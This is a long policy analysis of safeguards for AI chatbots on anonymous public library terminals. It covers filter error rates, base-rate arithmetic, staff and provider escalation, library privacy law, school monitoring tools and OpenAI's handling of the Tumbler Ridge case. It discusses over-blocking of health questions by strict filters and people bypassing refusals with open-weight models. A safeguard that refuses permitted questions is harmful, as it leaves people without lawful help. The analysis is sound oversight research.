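Providers can also limit what customers can ask a powerful model to do by offering it only through a narrow service. OpenAI's Codex Security Cloud uses models from the verified Daybreak Blue tier, but only to scan an organisation's code and prepare fixes. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services in which a security firm's own staff use the model and customers receive only the finished report or corrected code.

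### What library internet filters blocked

American libraries have more than twenty years of experience with topic restrictions. Under the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), passed in 2000, libraries that accept certain federal discounts or grants for internet access must filter obscene images and child pornography on all their computers. When minors are using the computers, libraries must also filter images harmful to minors. The act covers images, so it doesn't require libraries to filter a chatbot's text, though it could apply to images that a model generates. It explicitly doesn't require libraries to track any identifiable user.

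The American Library Association and others challenged the law, and a federal court in Philadelphia ruled in their favour in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The lead opinion relied partly on adults being able to ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn off the filter. Justice Kennedy added that adults could bring a new case if a library couldn't do this promptly. Justice Stevens dissented, partly because people who can't see what a filter hides may not know to ask.

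The best laboratory measurements date from about the same time. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, imitated teenagers' searches and sorted the results into health information, pornography and other pages. They then ran the pages through seven filters, six of which schools and libraries commonly used. These are the average results:

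| Filter setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Even the least restrictive setting blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites found by some searches on sexuality, such as searches for condoms and safe sex. The strictest setting blocked only slightly more pornography but about 17 times as much health information.

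Suppose that 100 of the example library's 10,000 daily exchanges sought forbidden material, 2,000 concerned health, and an AI filter had the same error rates. The least restrictive setting would stop 87 of the forbidden requests and 28 of the health questions. The strictest would stop four more forbidden requests, but also 452 more health questions. Actual AI filters have different error rates, but a library should measure this trade-off before choosing a strict setting.

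In the court case, an expert for the government examined records from libraries that used filters. Of the blocked pages that visitors had tried to open, 6 to 15 per cent had no content that met even the filter makers' own definitions of sexually explicit material. This study can't be compared directly with the laboratory test, because it started from blocked pages instead of all health pages. It also didn't measure how much the filters missed. Both studies are more than twenty years old, and the web and the filters have changed greatly since then.

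Libraries don't always handle unblocking as the Supreme Court assumed. The North Central Regional Library District in Washington State reviewed requests to open individual sites but wouldn't turn off its filter for adults. Several users sued, including Sarah Bradburn, who had tried to research drug and alcohol abuse. The state's highest court ruled in 2010 that the policy didn't violate the state constitution, and a federal court later also ruled for the library.

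An AI provider's safeguards are even harder to lift. A librarian can turn off the library's own web filter but not Fable's biology classifier, and can only suggest another model or help the visitor find a book. A library that adds its own topic filter to an AI service should therefore let staff switch it off. If a wrongly blocked request is still blocked by the provider's classifier, the library will then know to complain to the provider.

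### People who can go elsewhere

The main objection to venue gating is that a determined person who can't get help at the library can use a phone, open an account at home or run an open-weight model without safeguards. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. A library that offers a model from the previous year may therefore be withholding abilities that attackers can already get elsewhere.

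Web filters at home may similarly make little difference to what a person sees overall, even if they block most of the forbidden pages on one connection. Przybylski and Nash (2018), in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, used surveys to study whether young people in homes with filters saw less sexual content. They estimated that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing it.

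The objection is weaker for less determined people, some of whom will give up when the first model refuses. The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware than an ordinary home computer has, and a company that rents out access to one may require an account and a payment method. Raschka's three-month figure comes from general benchmark scores, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a particular dangerous skill.

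To weigh the two sides, let *b*, *r* and *f* again stand for the base rate, recall and false positive rate, and write *s* for the share of stopped people who get the same help elsewhere. For each attempt it really prevents, the restriction disturbs about

*f* / (*br*(1 − *s*))

harmless sessions. Suppose a strict topic filter stops 90 per cent of attempts and disturbs 5 per cent of harmless sessions, and 90 per cent of the people it stops succeed elsewhere. At the example library's base rate of one in 100,000, it would disturb about 56,000 harmless sessions for each attempt it prevented. If only half of those people succeeded elsewhere, the number would fall to about 11,000. A filter that disturbed 0.5 per cent of harmless sessions would bring the two figures down to about 5,600 and 1,100.

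How much disruption is acceptable depends on the harm being prevented. It might be reasonable to send 5,600 biology questions to a weaker model to prevent one serious attempt at a biological weapon, but it would not be reasonable to refuse 56,000 questions to prevent one scam.

Restrictions also burden the many ordinary library users who can't easily find another computer. A visitor who came because they have no phone credit or internet at home may go without an answer about their medicine. A person planning an attack has a strong reason to look for another computer, and can find one more easily if they have money and skill.

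A library can reduce this unfairness by comparing its restrictions with what anyone can get anonymously elsewhere. It gains little by banning questions that a person can ask logged-out ChatGPT on a phone. It has much more reason to withhold help that is available elsewhere only after verification, because an anonymous terminal could otherwise be the easiest place to get it.

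## Staff at the venue and escalation to people

Unlike a topic filter, a librarian can ask a visitor why they want to know something. *Escalation* means passing a flagged session to a person who decides what happens next. Its value depends on what that person can see, how quickly they can act and what they can legally do with the information.

Suppose a visitor to the example library asks a chatbot how quickly chlorine gas would fill a closed room. A classifier flags the question, and the model refuses. The visitor might be planning an attack, or might be a pool attendant filling in an accident report after a leak.

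### What each person can see

Three kinds of people could deal with this session. *Floor staff* are in the room and may notice something odd. An *alert recipient* is a library staff member who gets an automatic message when a classifier flags a session. A *provider reviewer* works for the AI company, reads flagged text and can contact the venue or the police.

| | Floor staff | Alert recipient | Provider reviewer |
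|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The visitor, the accident form on the desk, perhaps a glimpse of the screen | Terminal, time and type of concern; the text only if the system sends it | The whole conversation and the library's network address |
| Misses | Usually the question | The visitor and the form, until they walk over | The visitor, the form and any earlier sessions |
| Can act | Within a minute, if they notice anything | Within minutes | Probably after the visitor has left |
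| Can do | Talk to the visitor, end the session, call the police | The same | Restrict the service, contact the library or the police |

Floor staff will rarely notice misuse, because typing a question about chlorine looks much like typing one about a holiday. An alert solves this, but it has to come from the provider, an intermediary, or a classifier that the library runs itself.

The alert also has to arrive while the visitor is still there. If a session lasts half an hour and the flag is equally likely to come at any point, staff who take five minutes to reach the terminal will find 83 per cent of flagged visitors still there, and staff who take 15 minutes will find half.

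Provider reviewers are further away than venue staff and have more to read. OpenAI uses structured criteria to investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It doesn't promise a response time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to read.

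If a reviewer called the police about the chlorine question, the provider could give them the text, the time and the library's network address. All 50 terminals in the example library are in use all day, so the address and time would only narrow the sender to 50 people. Someone at the library would have to work out which terminal made the connection, and then who was using it.

OpenAI sometimes contacts people other than the police. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a message if the company's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The message contains only what the parents need to support the child, and they can't read the conversations. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a similar feature that will let adults name a trusted contact. Both features depend on accounts, but a library could ask a provider for something comparable in its contract, such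 as an alert that identifies the terminal and the type of concern without including the text.

### What staff may record and pass on

In the United States, state law sets most of the limits on what a library can disclose. New York's statute makes library records confidential if they contain a user's name or other identifying details. The library may disclose these records as far as its proper operation requires, and must disclose them if the user asks or a court orders it.

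In Illinois, a library may help a police officer identify a suspect, witness or victim without a court order if there is imminent danger of physical harm and no time to get one. The library still needs an order to hand over registration or borrowing records that show which materials or services a person used. Staff could therefore point out the person who sat at terminal 12, but might need a court order to reveal what that person had asked the AI model.

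Both laws are older than public chatbots, so a library needs legal advice on how they apply to a flagged session. The laws protect records, but they generally don't stop a librarian who sees a weapon or hears a threat from calling the police.

A cautious library would leave the visitor's question out of its incident notes. A note such as "Terminal 12, 2.15, automatic alert, spoke to visitor, no further action" is enough to check later how staff handled the case. Adding the question and a card number would create the kind of record that the library wipes its terminals to avoid.

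### What libraries ask of their staff

The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* advises libraries of all types to specify who reviews AI output, what training reviewers need, when they review it, and what authority they have to reject or escalate it. This advice is mainly about AI that helps staff with their own work, but it would also be a sensible outline for a procedure for handling flagged sessions.

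ALA also holds that people have a right to know why an automated system made a decision that affected them, so staff should tell the pool attendant that a safety filter caused the refusal. It wants local policies to forbid staff from entering visitors' reference questions into AI systems that the library hasn't approved for that use, so a librarian who can't judge the chlorine question shouldn't paste it into an unapproved chatbot for a second opinion.

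The guidance covers misuse by visitors only through a general principle that nobody should use AI to harm others, and it doesn't tell staff what to do if somebody tries. ALA's *Library AI Policy*, a template updated in July 2026, covers only employees. It forbids them to use AI for illegal activities and recommends disciplinary action if they break the rules. It also warns that a library may have to disclose AI-related material it keeps under Illinois's freedom of information law, which is another reason to keep incident notes short.

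Most libraries don't yet have an AI policy. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026) reports on a spring survey by Library Futures, a group that develops model policies. Of 327 public library workers, 9 per cent said their library had at least one AI policy, 21 per cent said it was writing one, 53 per cent said it had none and 17 per cent didn't know.

Most of the 29 people whose libraries had a policy rated it "not at all useful" for training staff. Fifteen answered a question about what their policy lacked, and 12 of them chose "patron usage", the most common answer. Fifteen people are too few to represent libraries in general, and patron usage covers much more than misuse. Still, the answers are consistent with the ALA documents, which also give much more guidance on how staff should use AI than on what to do about visitors.

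Evjy found that the 16 library systems in the November 2026 comparison mostly favour "responsible innovation" but vary widely in their attitudes to risk. The comparison's summary doesn't mention visitor misuse. For now, a librarian who receives an alert would probably have to use the library's ordinary rules of conduct, which cover threats and illegal acts on the premises but were not written for questions typed into a chatbot.

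### Alerts about schoolchildren

Schools have more experience with automatic alerts to staff. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. The software can notify school officials and the police.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the best available figures on how staff judged these alerts. The Associated Press obtained the data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Homework caused more than 200 of these false alarms, or about a quarter.

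That is roughly four alerts a day, close to the example library's five. But more than a third of the alerts in Lawrence concerned something officials took seriously, while only about one flag in 500 at the example library would. This is mainly because Gaggle looks for bullying, self-harm and threats, which are far more common among teenagers than attempts to build weapons. A library classifier that also looked for signs of suicide would find more real cases, but it would also search people's most private conversations.

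The number of alerts also depends heavily on the type of detector. When Lawrence introduced Gaggle, the alerts inundated staff, and a district leader apologised to them. The district's older keyword filter was far worse, with more detections than any staff could read. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, it produced 546,572 after Gaggle's launch, and a district official said a large majority were false because the filter couldn't determine context.

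Alerts can affect some groups more than others. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in one year Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10 per cent of the district's students and about a quarter of those at its arts school. One student at the arts school had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. In Lawrence, students in a photography class had to explain pictures that Gaggle had wrongly identified as nudity and deleted from their accounts.

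Journalism students in Lawrence objected that Gaggle could read their reporting. After they met the school board, the district removed the software from about 160 devices. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* reports that on the last day of school, one of the students received a paper she had written four years earlier, which Gaggle had now flagged. A wiped library terminal avoids this particular problem because it holds no old work to search.

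Staff can respond to an alert within minutes. A student in West Palm Beach, Florida, told Lurye that two classmates typed a threat about a teacher on a school computer, deleted it, and were "taken away like five minutes later". Responding that quickly could save lives if the threat was real.

Escalation can also do serious damage. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends. Her school's Gaggle software flagged it, and the police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left staff little room to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, and wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

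Mental health cases can have harsh consequences too. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

Officials in Lawrence credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a counsellor in Vancouver said that even minor alerts let her get to know students she hadn't met. These benefits are plausible, but none of the figures comes from a comparison with similar schools that didn't use the software, so we can't tell how many of the threats staff would have discovered anyway.

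The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* reports that the district's $162,000 contract ended in summer 2025 and that the district hadn't renewed it for the following school year. By then, current and former students were suing, and the newspaper quotes their claim that the district searched all students' protected expression without suspecting them of anything. The district denied violating their rights. Public libraries in the United States are also government bodies, so a library that scanned every session to alert its staff might face similar claims.

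In one respect, alerts would be harder for a library to use than for a school. A school counsellor can look up a student's history, call the parents and check on the student again the next week, but library staff are dealing with a stranger who may leave in 15 minutes.

### Can shop assistants spot a suspicious customer?

Governments already rely on people with little training to notice suspicious purchases. Some household and garden chemicals can be made into explosives, and shops that sell them often have to report customers who behave oddly. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) lists staff training and audits among the possible controls. The audits include mystery shopping, in which a tester poses as a customer to see what staff do.

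Test purchases of explosives ingredients, in which some testers act suspiciously and others shop normally, would be close to the test a library needs. But published pass rates for such tests are hard to find. The available results come from age checks, which are less demanding for staff.

*Shops fail corrosive test purchases* (JoTS Online, 2025) reports that eight out of ten shops sold corrosive products to under-age volunteers in a test in Gloucestershire, England. *One in four retailers sells knives to children, survey reveals* (Hudson, 2018) describes a much larger test by Serve Legal, a company that carries out age checks for retailers. Teenagers tried to buy knives on more than 2,350 visits to British shops, and staff failed to ask for proof of age on 26 per cent of those visits. The pass rate was little better than ten years earlier.

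Shop assistants in these tests had a clear rule and could see that the customer looked young. Librarians have no such rule, and a dangerous visitor may look like everyone else. But librarians don't face the pressures on a busy shop assistant, who has a customer waiting and could lose a sale. The results give reason to doubt that a training session alone would make library staff reliable, but because of these differences they can't be used to estimate how often staff would succeed.

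Test purchases also measure only how often staff fail to challenge suspicious customers. They don't show how many innocent customers the same staff would challenge, which matters more in a library. Guidance for shops typically treats customers as suspicious if they won't give their name or explain what a product is for. Visitors to an anonymous terminal are entitled to withhold both their name and their purpose, and many will.

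### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-documented case of provider escalation involves the account that OpenAI banned in June 2025, eight months before its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the company's decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to O'Leary (2026), reviewers also considered telling the police but found no credible and imminent planning.

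The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026), crediting The Wall Street Journal, reported that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees debated whether to contact the police. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity. Edelson is a law firm that campaigns against OpenAI over the case, so it is an interested party.

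OpenAI also argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The arrest in Tennessee shows this worry has some basis. But the company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

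It isn't known whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting eight months later. That would have depended on what the police already knew and what they did with the information.

Several steps in the case depended on an account, including some that failed:

| Step | At a terminal without accounts |
|---|---|
| An automated system flags the conversations | Possible, one session at a time |
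| Reviewers read them | Possible, if the provider keeps the text |
| Reviewers look for a pattern over time | Only by matching texts, which is unreliable |
| The provider bans the user | Impossible; it can only end the session |
| The provider looks for new accounts by the banned user | Impossible, because there are no accounts to compare |
| The provider considers a referral to the police | Possible, but with a time and a building instead of a user |
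| After an attack, the provider uses the person's name to find their other activity | Impossible, unless the person typed their name or similar details |

The last step led OpenAI to the second account, which it then shared with the police. If the same person had used a library terminal, the conversations might have stayed in the provider's logs with nothing to connect them to the attack. Yet OpenAI's system for finding banned users who returned missed this person even with an account to work from.

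### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's older rule was fairly strict. In Futurism, Al-Sibai quoted the company as saying it might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By the time of the letter to the minister, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence might not tell a chatbot the target, means and time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account under the new rules.

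She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. Of these, only detecting returning users clearly requires accounts. A direct contact for police could also help with an anonymous session, since an officer might reach the library while the visitor was still there.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, or over two a day. OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so the number doesn't show how much difference the new criteria made. To judge the criteria, outsiders would also need to know how many cases reviewers read and how many referrals involved a real danger.

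In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even if they showed no sign of violent intent, and that it could end chats that dwelt on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of the limits apply regardless of age. Such limits can work for logged-out visitors because they don't depend on who is typing. OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report for 2027.

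Important details of the case may come out in court. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In February, the province's privacy commissioner had asked the company for its policies and its products' specific interactions with the shooter. The company didn't comply and is now asking a court to review the commissioner's order to produce the documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

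### Five false flags a day

Suppose the example library sent its five false flags a day to a staff member, who spent ten minutes on each one walking over, talking to the visitor and writing a note. That would take 50 minutes a day. Flags would arrive about every two hours, and only about one in twelve would come while the staff member was still dealing with the previous one. A library with 50 terminals could probably manage this.

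The library expects one dangerous session every 100 days. In that time, staff would spend about 83 hours on 500 harmless visitors, and they would then have good reason to assume that the next alert was false too. A less precise classifier would make the job unmanageable. Several of the safeguards described earlier could flag 50 sessions a day, and handling those alerts would take more than eight hours, one person's entire working day.

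Staff might also be unable to tell a legitimate user from an attacker. The pool attendant can explain the accident and show the form, but an attacker can also claim to work at a pool, and a librarian with no training in chemistry can't test the story with follow-up questions. The conversation may still deter someone who was relying on going unnoticed.

The library could alert staff only after a second flag in the same session. This would cut the work from 83 hours to just over eight, based on the earlier estimate of about 50 harmless sessions with two flags in 100 days. Staff would not hear about someone who asked only one dangerous question, but the classifier would already have blocked it.

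Provider reviewers could judge the text better, but they would have many libraries to cover. A thousand libraries of this size would produce 5,000 false flags a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 417 hours, or a full working day for 52 people. If reviewers read only sessions with a second flag, five or six people could do it.

An alert should go straight to the police only if it suggests that someone is in immediate danger. For other alerts, a reviewer at the provider could read the text first and contact the library if staff could do something useful. This would keep most visitors' questions away from people who might know them, though it would often be too slow to reach the visitor.

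### Help and surveillance

Unlike a distant reviewer, library staff can see that a visitor is crying, that a teenager is being pressured by someone standing behind the chair, or that half of a computer class is typing the same odd question from a worksheet. They can also act immediately. After the chatbot wrongly flagged the pool attendant's question and refused to answer, a librarian could find the chemical's safety sheet or the number of a poison control centre.

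But people may stop asking if they think staff will see their questions. No one appears to have measured this at AI terminals. If one visitor in 100 avoided a lawful question for this reason, about ten people a day would leave the example library without an answer, twice as many as the classifier wrongly flags. This would probably affect questions about abuse, addiction or immigration most.

The burden would also fall unevenly. Someone with a computer at home might visit three times in 100 days and have a 1.5 per cent chance of a false flag. Someone who depends on the library and comes every day would have a 39 per cent chance, even if their questions were no riskier. Staff who watch the room are likely to add their own biases, for example by paying more attention to teenagers, people who seem homeless or people who speak another language. A visitor's appearance may also affect how staff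 treat them after an automatic alert, even though the alert itself doesn't depend on it.

A library could avoid much of this by letting the visitor decide whether to involve staff. When the model refuses a question, the screen could show a button that calls a librarian, and staff would learn of the refusal only if the visitor pressed it. If half of the wrongly flagged visitors did so, staff would get two or three requests for help a day. An attacker would not press the button, so the library would still depend on the classifier to refuse and on the provider to review the most serious cases.
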